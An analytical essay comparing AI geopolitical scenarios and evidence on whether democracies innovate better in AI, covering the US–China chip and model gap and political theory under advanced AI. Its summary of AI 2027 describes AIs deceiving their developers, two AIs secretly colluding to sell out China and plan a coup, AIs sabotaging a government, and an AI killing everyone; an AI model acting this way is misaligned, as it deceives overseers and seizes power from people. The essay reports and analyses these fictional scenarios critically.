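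Anthropic uses "democracies" partly as a label for the United States and its allies, and its account of the contest over chips would read the same with either term. The label is accurate for the supply chain, because the partners Anthropic names (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands) are all democracies. It fits the customers less well, since American companies are building large data centres in the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy.

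But Anthropic also makes a causal claim that would no longer hold if the label were changed. Autocrats have always needed people to watch and punish other people, and sometimes those people refuse. AI could do the work instead, so an autocracy with the best AI could repress people far more than any has before. Here regime type affects how governments use AI, but it does little to explain who gets the best AI first, which in both scenarios depends on chips and on access to American models.

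*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, assumes that AGI exists or is about to. It goes through four phases: both superpowers are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. Political effects are one of five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power, alongside economic growth, influence over information, new weapons and loss of control. CNAS stresses that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and influence, and might fail.

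Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman also start from the technology. In their essay, reprinted by Kritik Bakış as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, one axis runs from superintelligence, an AI far beyond humans that keeps improving itself, to AI that is impressive but uneven and eventually hits limits. Another is how easily a lagging country can catch up. Even a narrow lead might be decisive if superintelligence is possible; otherwise, spreading useful AI through the economy matters more than reaching the frontier first.

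*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, tells a single story instead of using axes. The story splits in late 2027, when the leading American developer discovers that its AI has been deceiving it. In one ending, the company races on and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and China becomes a democracy.

| Scenario set | What separates its futures | Regime type | Role |
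|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Six uncertainties, grouped by the pace of AI progress | Absent from the uncertainties | Minor outcome |
| Özcan and colleagues | Nine yes-or-no questions, summarised as speed and concentration | Absent from the questions | None |
| Pavel and colleagues | Centralised or decentralised development, and who gains | Implied by naming the United States and China | Label at most |
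| Brannen | US computing capacity and adoption | Mostly implied | Minor cause, to democracies' disadvantage |
| Anthropic | Whether Washington tightens its controls | Explicit | Label, and cause of how states use AI |
| CNAS | Which of the two countries has AGI | Mostly implied | Label; politics among the outcomes |
| Sullivan and Feldman | How far AI progress goes and how easy it is to catch up | Absent from these axes | None |
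| Kokotajlo and colleagues | One decision to race or slow down | Explicit in one ending | Outcome |

### Documented borrowing and mere resemblance

The Centre for Future Generations documents its influences best. It names four earlier projects that inspired its own, not including *Global Trends*: a RAND study of emerging technology after 2035, Shell's 2025 energy security scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways of climate research, and Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 timeline, *What 2026 Looks Like*.

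The team also says it learned from RAND how to test a technological future against outside shocks, and from Shell how geopolitics and scarce resources can speed up or hold back the adoption of a technology. The climate pathways reminded it to place AI within broader patterns of inequality and governments' capacity to act. That lesson had little effect on the framework, because none of the nine questions is about how well a government can carry out its decisions.

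The most important method AI scenario builders have taken from geopolitical foresight is morphological analysis, which lists every combination of possible answers and removes the contradictory ones. The Centre for Future Generations adopted it after seeing it used in Norwegian security planning, and felt confirmed in its choice when the British government published AI scenarios built the same way. The Government Office for Science combined the method with the workshops described in its own foresight handbook.

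A two-axis grid can include regime type only by leaving out another factor, but morphological analysis can add it as a further question. With nine questions, the team had 36 pairs to check for contradictions. A tenth question would have added nine more pairs, which is not enough extra work to justify leaving out a factor that matters.

The two fields also share people, though this is weaker evidence of borrowing. Barry Pavel, the RAND study's lead author, previously ran the Atlantic Council centre where Mathew Burrows worked after writing *Global Trends 2030*. Sullivan had just become national security adviser when the National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends 2040* for the new administration, so he was one of its intended readers. Sam Brannen appears to be the analyst who published four scenarios for the geopolitical order of 2025–30 at a Washington think tank in 2020, which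 depended on the relative power of the United States and China. If he is, the OpenAI grid is a narrower version of that earlier one, with chips and customers in place of power in general.

AI scenario writers borrow at least as much from one another as from geopolitical foresight. The 20 experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations included Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland from *AI 2027*, Jeff Alstott from RAND, and three people from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, which has published its own *AI National Security Scenarios*. The Centre for Future Generations also used the computing forecasts behind *AI 2027* as an upper limit for its own. At RAND, four of the seven people who wrote the 2025 study had already worked on *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), which argued that countries could rise or fall depending on how they manage AI. A mistake or blind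 spot in one of these projects could therefore easily turn up in the others, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent projects would be.

Other similarities can be explained without borrowing. The Government Office for Science tells its stories from 2030, looking back on a slowdown "after 2028", much as the National Intelligence Council looks back from 2040. Both this device and memorable names are standard in scenario writing. Brannen's *Global AI with Chinese Characteristics* recalls the "innovation system with Chinese characteristics" in the Atlantic Council's *China ascendant*, but both phrases adapt a slogan that the Chinese Communist Party has used since the 1980s.

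Kokotajlo and colleagues also had an obvious reason, apart from *Global Trends*, to focus *AI 2027* on two rival powers and their allies, since the United States and China have most of the chips. In the scenario, European leaders call for their own AI project but lack the capability, while countries in the Middle East, Africa and South America look on uneasily. *AI 2027* does add an actor that the National Intelligence Council's five scenarios lack, an AI company whose decisions matter as much as a government's.

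That leaves causal claims, above all the claim in *Renaissance of Democracies* that openness helps innovation. Anthropic comes closest to making it when it credits the American lead partly to an "exceptionally innovative ecosystem of companies in democratic nations". In its first scenario, much as in the Council's, the leading countries attract talent and partners and write the rules. But Anthropic never argues that elections or a free press made those companies innovative. It also credits export controls, without which it says China would have had everything it needed to match or beat American AI, so part of the lead it describes depends on keeping chips from a rival rather than on openness.

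The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, doesn't use the claim. Its *Why America Wins* attributes the American lead to "compute", meaning computing capacity. The best chips come from Taiwan, whose factories depend on equipment from the United States and its allies. In its account, China stays three to six months behind through 2028, even after stealing American secrets and models. The same reasoning would favour China if that equipment came from Chinese suppliers.

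Commercial interest may also affect how AI companies describe competition with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that AI companies benefit from promoting the idea of a race against a China that threatens American democracy. Anthropic would gain if Washington stopped Chinese competitors from copying its models. That interest is a reason to judge its claims about repression separately from the case for export controls. It doesn't make those claims false, and Anthropic cites facial recognition and mass data collection in Xinjiang as evidence for them.

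### How China becomes democratic in AI 2027

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* resembles *Renaissance of Democracies* in outline, but the causes are almost entirely different. In both, the United States takes the lead in technology, prosperity follows, and democracy has spread by the end.

After slowing down, the American developer, a fictional company called OpenBrain, rebuilds its AI so that researchers can read its reasoning and correct its goals. By April 2028 it has a superintelligence, Safer-4, that does what its owners want. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, suspects that its own AI has hidden goals but can't afford to fall further behind. The Communist Party settles for a quick fix, which fails. From there the story runs as follows:

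1. In June 2028 American diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts that the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, is probably working against them. The Chinese suspect a trick.
2. In July DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and offers to sell the country out.
3. The two AIs divide up the resources of outer space according to their strength. For a few percent more, DeepCent-2 will let the Americans replace the Chinese government.
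4. They also draft a peace treaty as a decoy. Both countries begin replacing their chips with new ones that can only run an AI built to enforce the real deal. The White House knows the truth and Beijing doesn't.
5. Around 2030 large pro-democracy protests break out in China. The Party tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the effort.
6. A bloodless coup follows, with the help of drones, and then democratic elections. The AIs on both sides had planned it for years.

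In *Renaissance of Democracies*, by contrast, China never becomes a democracy.

| | *Renaissance of Democracies* | Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the American lead | Open societies do better research | More computing capacity, and AI that obeys its owners |
| China's economy | Stagnates under repression and debt | Builds robots and factories at great speed |
| The Communist Party | Keeps power | Falls around 2030 |
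| How democracy spreads | Countries imitate successful governments | AIs sabotage repression and organise a coup |
| Democracy in the United States | Public trust recovers | Elections continue, but a small committee controls the AI |

Regime type in *AI 2027* is an outcome of computing capacity and control of AI. If a single party ruled the United States, with the same chips and the same obedient AI, DeepCent-2 would have made the same offer, because it was bargaining with the stronger side. Safer-4's options included turning China into "a US puppet state", and whether the Chinese people get elections depends on what the Americans who control Safer-4 want.

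Democracy doesn't explain why the American AI is obedient either. In the race ending, the same country with the same institutions makes the mistake that China makes in the other ending, and everyone dies. A free press plays a part just before the story splits. According to the AI Futures Project's summary, the public learns that OpenBrain's AI has been lying to its researchers, which causes an outcry. But this happens in both endings, so it gives Americans a chance to slow down without determining whether they take it.

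In *AI 2027*, the Party relies on AI to put down protests, and the AI helps to overthrow it. The scenario shares a premise with Anthropic's argument about repression, that a government's survival depends on whoever carries out its orders. Autocracy may become harder to remove than ever if the AI obeys, but *AI 2027* adds the possibility that the AI disobeys and the regime loses power without any soldier or police officer changing sides.

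The state of American democracy in this ending is just as uncertain. An Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, including the president, controls Safer-4. One co-author told Lawfare that the committee has this power because its members choose the AI's goals. The committee gives both major parties equal access to AI advice in the 2028 election, partly from idealism and partly because members fear that someone would expose them if they didn't. Congress, the courts and the public would object to a rigged election, so democratic institutions do restrain the committee. But six months before the vote, the government releases a public version of Safer-4 with secret instructions to improve people's feelings about AI.

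In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that this arrangement cannot last. The committee must eventually either hand its power to Congress and the public or use AI to subvert democracy, perhaps permanently, and they consider both plausible. So the ending in which China holds free elections leaves open whether the United States will keep holding meaningful ones. The world government that follows has United Nations branding and "obvious US control", so the same uncertainty extends to everyone else.

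This ending has no documented link to *Renaissance of Democracies*. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they worked by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and relied on background research, expert interviews and trend extrapolation. They don't mention any geopolitical scenarios as a model for the ending.

Each of the two is the hopeful scenario in its set. The AI Futures Project admits that the slowdown ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. Chinese democracy therefore appears in the part of *AI 2027* that is least like a forecast. The team also stresses that it is predicting, not recommending, and that the ending rests on optimistic assumptions about how easily people can learn to control AI. In 2026 the same team described the future it would want in a separate document, *AI 2040*, and this separation makes both its hopes and its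 forecasts easier to criticise. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post about that scenario, calls it a wish list and not another prediction.

### Reasons for leaving domestic politics out

The Centre for Future Generations considered making the 2024 US presidential election one of its nine core factors. It decided against this because the election mattered mainly through its effects on export controls, the release of models that anyone can download, and the likelihood of an arms race with China. The team wanted factors that were as independent of one another as possible, so that each would add something new.

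This rule is sensible for a list but works badly for politics. One president can loosen export controls, which narrows the American lead, and make a deal with Beijing, which ends the arms race. The lead and the arms race then change together because they share a cause. Leaving that cause out makes them look more independent than they are, so a team that removes unlikely combinations could misjudge which ones are unlikely.

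The Government Office for Science gives a different reason. Its scenarios contain no new British government policies, so that departments can use them to test their own. The office describes its approach as "techno-political" and lists what this leaves out. For example, public trust might be among the most important influences on how widely people use AI, especially if it pushed the government to intervene, but such interventions are outside the scenarios' scope. This is a good reason to leave out British politics, but it doesn't apply to whether India or the United States becomes more or less democratic by 2030, which British officials can't control and might well need to plan for.

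Anthropic lists four fronts on which countries compete in AI. The fourth is resilience, meaning the ability to stay politically stable while AI transforms the economy. The company calls resilience important but says that it won't focus on it. This omission matters more than it does in the British scenarios, because both of Anthropic's scenarios assume that the United States is still a democracy in 2028 and that its allies still follow its lead.

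Simplicity is a better defence for a single story like *AI 2027*. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the scenario unrealistically smooth. MIRI argues that real life would include shocks such as wild tariffs on chips, a terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, a chief executive who turns out to be a criminal, or rash laws from Congress. It adds that such shocks can slow AI down more than good luck can speed it up.

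The criticism is right, but it doesn't mean the scenario should have included a shock. Suppose there are ten possible shocks, each with an independent 10 percent chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is 65 percent, so a story without any is probably wrong. But the chance of no shock is still 35 percent, about nine times the 4 percent chance that one particular shock happens and the other nine don't. An author who can tell only one story therefore has good reason to leave the shocks out and warn readers about them. That reason doesn't apply to an author with five or ten stories, because a set of stories is meant to cover such surprises, including a change of regime in a major power.

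Authors may also fear that readers will take a scenario as an attack on a party or a politician. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they invented OpenBrain and DeepCent to avoid singling out real companies. They also leave politicians unnamed, without giving a reason. Their Vice President still runs in the 2028 primaries, at a time when the leading AI company has a net approval rating of about −20 percent. The Vice President trails badly in the spring but wins after the treaty with China. An opponent demands that Congress control the AI instead of an unelected committee. Anyone can work out whose administration is in office in 2027, but the plot depends on the powers of a committee, a Congress and an electorate, and it would work with a president from either party.

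## Do democracies innovate better in AI, as the democratic scenario assumes?

*Renaissance of Democracies* depends on the claim that open societies do better research, in AI as in other fields. Cross-country studies give this claim little support. American companies make the best AI models, but the United States also has far more chips and capital than China, so its lead is weak evidence of what elections or a free press contribute.

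### Arguments on both sides

The philosopher Karl Popper held that knowledge grows when people are free to criticise it. An engineer who reports a failure saves others from repeating it, but engineers may keep quiet if the ruling party has endorsed the project. Economists add that people invest more in new ideas when no ruler can seize the profits. Scientists can also move to places where they can speak and travel freely, as Chinese and Russian scientists do in the scenario.

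Some of these advantages do not require democracy, as the example of Singapore shows, and a democracy can refuse visas to foreign engineers.

The case for autocracy usually starts with central direction. *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, covers the opening of an AI data centre in Inner Mongolia with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. Chinese industry experts told the newspaper that such projects demonstrate the country's "institutional advantages". But the newspaper also reports that companies choose the area for its cheap land and electricity and its cool climate, which a democracy could offer too.

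A better argument for autocratic innovation rests on data and state demand. Police who film whole cities collect training data that no private company could gather, and they can buy software that uses it.

### Growth and patents

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 away from it. Countries tend to become democratic during an economic slump, and some recovery might follow anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. The researchers therefore compared countries whose output had followed similar paths in the preceding years. In a separate test, they used regional waves of democratization, which make a transition more likely for reasons unrelated to a country's own economy.

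These methods gave similar answers. After 25 years, a country that became democratic had a GDP per head about 20 to 25 percent higher than if it had stayed autocratic, or roughly 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points of extra growth a year. Acemoglu also co-wrote the 2008 study that found almost no effect of income on democracy. The two results are compatible because the studies tested opposite directions of causation.

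The extra growth does not seem to come from better technology. After a transition, more children went to school, fewer died, and governments collected more tax and carried out more economic reforms. Better technology should raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, but Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect on it. Their three estimates of the effect after 25 years ranged from about −12 to +7 percent, and chance could explain any of them.

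*Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) tested Popper's idea more directly, using patents from 156 countries between 1964 and 2010. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose one country files 100 patents a year before it becomes democratic and 150 ten years later, while another stays autocratic and goes from 80 to 130. Both gain 50, so the estimated effect of democracy is zero, although the first country files more patents throughout. The study found that democracies innovate more than autocracies, but that becoming a democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, or their originality.

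A country can become 20 percent richer without inventing anything, if more of its children finish school and its factories install machines designed elsewhere. The growth study is therefore weak evidence about innovation, and the flat patent numbers in the other study do not show that democracy has no effect on growth.

Both studies are also better evidence about countries that are catching up than about those at the frontier. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the typical electoral democracies in their data include Bangladesh, Indonesia, Kyrgyzstan and Nepal, none of which was competing to invent the next general-purpose technology. Patents are a particularly poor measure of AI innovation, because some developers keep their best methods secret and others publish them for anyone to use.

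Democracy could still help indirectly. In *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024) found that democracy affects innovation mainly through information processing, roughly how a society gathers and uses knowledge, and less through market-friendly institutions. This is close to Popper's reasoning. But such a benefit should eventually raise the number of patents after a transition to democracy too, unless some drawback of democratization cancels it out or the statistical controls hide it.

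### Police contracts and facial recognition in China

The most detailed evidence on AI itself comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combines Chinese data on 9,267 episodes of local unrest from 2014 to 2020, almost three million government purchasing contracts, and the software that 7,837 facial-recognition companies had registered with a ministry. One of the contracts, from a city police department in Heilongjiang, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

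Local police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after an episode of unrest. A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for software, so the researchers also looked at unrest predicted from the weather, which does not depend on a city's budget, and found a similar result. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets led to less unrest in places where the police already had more of this software than in places where they had less. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks made no such difference.

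Two years after its first police contract in an area with unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 49 percent. Some of these were for commercial customers. Companies with police contracts gained more than companies that sold to other public bodies in areas with as much unrest, and companies without contracts did not appear to lose out.

This counts against *Renaissance of Democracies*, in which the National Intelligence Council blames "increasing societal controls and monitoring" for stifling innovation in China and Russia, because the government's wish to monitor people led to more innovation in facial recognition.

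But the study doesn't show that autocracy helps innovation overall, because every company in it was Chinese. It measures what a police contract adds for a company already operating under one-party rule. If fear of the government cut every company's output by a third, comparing those companies with each other would not show it. Beraja and colleagues accept that risks such as expropriation could outweigh the benefit, and they do not claim that repression is the main source of Chinese innovation in AI.

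State demand can also drive innovation in a democracy. The researchers' own examples include DARPA, the US military research agency whose work led to the internet. Autocrats may have a special reason to buy surveillance software, but a democracy that wants better drones or vaccines can support its suppliers in much the same way.

The result is also narrower than "AI innovation" suggests. Beraja and colleagues describe the new products as mostly small inventions, and only 1 percent of the companies with these police contracts exported anything. The data cover only facial recognition, so they cannot show whether the contracts drew engineers away from other kinds of AI. Language models depend less on data from the police because they learn largely from text and code, much of which developers in any country can collect.

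### The American lead in late 2026

The leading models still come from the United States. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one Capabilities Index. It found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 had been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, in data to the end of 2025.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones by the end of that year, while the United States would keep its advantage in chips. It was right about chips but wrong about models, as measured by Epoch's index. China's DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 145. A version of OpenAI's o3 released in April had scored 147, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154 by November.

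For 2026, the best comparison is between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag of open models behind closed ones at four months for January to May. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October, when the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. These figures do not compare countries directly, since American companies also release open models and some Chinese models are closed. But where the best open model is Chinese, China's overall lag on the same tests cannot be larger than the open-weight lag.

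The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably more accurate. In November, Ahmed put the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). Chinese developers face pressures including export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

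The gap looks smaller in percentages than in months. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall in performance at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 percent in October. Both measures can be right. If the best American model scores 90 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 87, a score American models first reached seven months ago, the gap is both about 3 percent and seven months.

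The gap in computing capacity is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres for Epoch. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on its buildings, which show how much power the equipment inside can use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were there. Their estimate was about 113,000 Huawei chips with the computing power of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. The true figure could plausibly be from 36,000 to 141,000.

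Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Given the uncertainty in the Horinger estimate, the share could be from 3 to 12 percent. Comparing two sites provides only weak evidence about national totals, but Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

China's difficulty in making chips explains much of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, as Huawei can get from domestic suppliers in 2026. It expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives a rough ratio of total output:

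- 2026: 73 × 3 = about 220
- 2028: 11 × 9 = about 100

Huawei would be catching up, but from very far behind. Chinese developers can also use other domestic chips and the Nvidia chips they already have, so China's total capacity is larger than this.

A policy change in Washington could narrow the gap faster than Huawei can, without any change in China's regime type. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

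Chinese developers are only months behind in models despite this large disadvantage in chips. They may be unusually good at using limited computing power, which would count against the idea that repression stifles research. They may also be following American companies along a known path at much lower cost, partly through distillation. The second explanation fits the scenario better than the first, but the size of the lag alone is not enough to tell which is right. The gap in models could also still grow, because chips take time to affect models.

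China's AI industry does not look centrally planned either. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones, so by that count the autocracy has more competition.

### Talent and control over companies

Evidence on where researchers work supports part of the scenario. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), the Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did. American AI therefore continues to benefit from people educated in China, though they may have stayed for salaries, colleagues or computing power as much as for political freedom.

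China can also do without many of those who leave. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston examined the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025). More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

Governments can change these flows of talent without changing how they gain or lose power. In September 2025 the United States imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B visa, a main route for foreign engineers. The next month China introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers. Both policies work against the scenario's assumption that talent moves to democracies.

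The Chinese government's control over companies could discourage people from starting businesses or returning to China. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view for about three months after criticising financial regulators in October 2020. Beraja and colleagues describe this as a detention and use it to show that even the most successful entrepreneurs are not safe. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. However, Alibaba has become one of the country's leading developers of AI models since Ma's disappearance.

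Censorship may hinder AI innovation less than it seems to. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and many must pass a security assessment. The rules exempt systems that companies do not offer to the public, so a developer can build a capable model first and restrict its answers later.

Pressure over chips is a clearer example of harm. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. The training failed repeatedly, and the company returned to Nvidia chips, which delayed the release. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, which helps explain the failures. But TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner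 Mongolia* (2026) suggests that the company now expects to rely heavily on Huawei. Central direction delayed one model, but it may eventually make the industry less vulnerable to American export controls.

### Why two countries cannot settle the question

The United States and China differ in many ways at once, and most of the differences could affect AI.

| Difference | How it helps American AI | Would it disappear if China became a democracy? |
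|---|---|---|
| Chips | American companies can buy the best chips in large numbers | Not soon, because factories and suppliers take years to build |
| Export controls | They limit what Chinese developers can buy | Possibly, if Washington then saw China as less of a threat |
| Capital | Private AI investment in 2024 was about $109 billion, against $9 billion in China, according to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* | Partly, if investors now fear arbitrary interference |
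| Immigration | Many leading researchers come from abroad | Not necessarily, because American visa policy and salaries could stay the same |

Because the data cover only two countries, which differ in at least four ways, many explanations fit equally well. For example, free debate could account for the whole American lead, but so could chips.

Regime type may itself cause some of these differences. If the United States restricts chip sales to China because China is an autocracy, then autocracy does hold back Chinese AI, but by cutting China off from suppliers, which is a different mechanism from the one in *Renaissance of Democracies*. The restrictions may not depend on regime type at all, since the United States also pressed Japan, a democracy and an ally, over semiconductors in the 1980s.

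Adding more countries makes the democratic explanation look weaker. France, Germany, Japan and South Korea are rich democracies, but none makes models that compete with the best American ones, and China is ahead of all four. In May 2025, Mistral Medium 3, from France's leading AI company, scored 135 on Epoch's index, below the 139 that China's DeepSeek-R1 had scored in January. The two countries with the best models also have the largest economies, which suggests that size matters more than regime type. This comparison is also limited, because China's models might be better or worse if its people could vote its leaders out.

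American AI has not visibly suffered from the country's democratic decline in 2025 either. A year or two is too short for a real test, since the researchers, chips and companies behind today's models were mostly in place before 2025.

Studies that follow individual researchers could avoid some of these problems. The United States has long used a lottery to allocate H-1B visas when applications exceed the limit, so chance decides which of several similar applicants can work there. Comparing the later research of lottery winners and losers would show how moving to the United States affects a scientist's output. To isolate the effect of political freedom, the study would still have to account for better pay and access to more chips.

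## Where do political scenarios that ignore the nature of the technology fail for advanced AI?

All the evidence on democracy and innovation comes from a time when people did the research. In *Renaissance of Democracies*, the National Intelligence Council assumes that people will keep doing it. The scenario is technology-agnostic, in that its politics would be the same if cheap fusion power replaced AI. Such a scenario does little harm if AI turns out to resemble electricity or the internet, but it could badly mislead planners if companies build advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work of skilled people, including much of AI research.

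### What the Council expected of AI

In the technology chapter of *Global Trends 2040*, the National Intelligence Council singles out AI, biotechnology, and materials and manufacturing. It expects AI to bring better healthcare, safer transport, personalised teaching and higher crop yields by 2040, and to transform almost every industry. It expects AI to eliminate some jobs but "human-machine teaming" to be common in many other jobs, so it mainly recommends education and retraining to address unemployment. It estimates that biotechnology could affect 20 percent of the world's economic activity by 2040, but gives no such figure for AI.

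A chart in the same chapter plots machine intelligence from 1970 to 2060. It shows single-task systems progressing from aircraft autopilots to self-driving cars, followed by artificial general intelligence, with a note that its emergence and capability are unclear. That uncertainty was fair in March 2021, twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But none of the Council's five scenarios depends on artificial general intelligence, even though a development this important and uncertain was an obvious candidate for a scenario axis.

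Forecasters now discuss much nearer dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The most important evidence for Lifland and colleagues came from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4 percent in even their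 most aggressive model.

A forecast that moves this far in three months could easily move again. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable benchmarks was about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this figure to 75 percent in July. The new forecast rests on several methods that mostly point to 2027 or 2028, but some of them share the weakness of depending on data about one company or on staff's reports of their own productivity.

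Direct tests of AI as a researcher have had less impressive results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test used only one human discovery for comparison, and developers have released stronger models since.

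Google DeepMind was also more cautious at first. In October 2026 it reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. By late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if progress would have slowed without AI's help.

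Nobody can yet say when artificial general intelligence might arrive, but more than half of the strategists in the Atlantic Council's survey expected it by 2036, within the period that *Global Trends 2040* covers. A set of scenarios for that period should include at least one in which it arrives.

### AI can change faster than governments do

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through that period, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. Three years is not unusually slow for a law in a union of 27 countries, but the leading AI models can be replaced several times while it is being passed.

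A democracy corrects a failed policy after journalists and voters notice the failure, a new government takes office, and that government changes the law. The next US presidential election is in November 2028. If AI outperforms top experts before then, the most important decisions will be made within a single presidential term, and voters will judge them only afterwards. A scenario author would then learn more from asking who holds office, and with what powers, than from asking which political system performs better over twenty years. Reviewers had already told the Council that earlier editions underestimated the speed of change, and AI could make that error larger.

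Governments can also act within days, usually by executive order. In early June 2026, President Trump issued an order on advanced AI that called for a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Heath (2026) objected in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and was meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. A democracy that acts quickly may therefore lose some oversight, because the fastest tools are often those that legislatures and courts control least. An autocrat who already rules by decree has less oversight to lose.

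### Rulers may need fewer people

Many theories of democracy start from rulers' need for cooperation. Workers produce a country's wealth, taxpayers fund the state and soldiers defend it, so they can all demand something in return.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed one such theory in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). When citizens threaten to revolt, a rich elite can promise them a larger share of the country's income, but it can break the promise once the crowds go home. Giving citizens the vote makes the promise credible. In a simplified version, with a chance of failure added, citizens gain from a revolt if

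p × (1 − m) > s

where p is the chance that the revolt succeeds, m is the share of the economy that the fighting destroys, and s is the citizens' current share of income. Suppose that m is 30 percent, that successful rebels take everything left, and that failed rebels get nothing.

| Situation | Chance of success | Expected share from revolt | Current share | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
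| Before advanced AI | 90% | 63% | 60% | Yes, barely |
| AI replaces most workers but not soldiers | 90% | 63% | 20% | Yes, clearly |
| AI replaces most workers and soldiers | 10% | 7% | 20% | No |

AI gives citizens more reason to revolt but makes it harder for them to do so, and it matters a great deal which effect comes first. If office workers lose their jobs years before machines can police a city, citizens will have those years to force the elite to share the gains.

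In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the main statement of selectorate theory, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that a leader stays in power by keeping the support of a winning coalition, the people whose backing is essential. An autocrat with $1 billion to spend can give 10,000 officers and officials $100,000 each. A democratic leader who divided the same sum among 10 million voters could give each only $100, so good schools and roads are a better way to win their support. If AI takes over most of the officers' and officials' work, the autocrat might need only the 200 people who control the AI, and could pay each of them $5 million.

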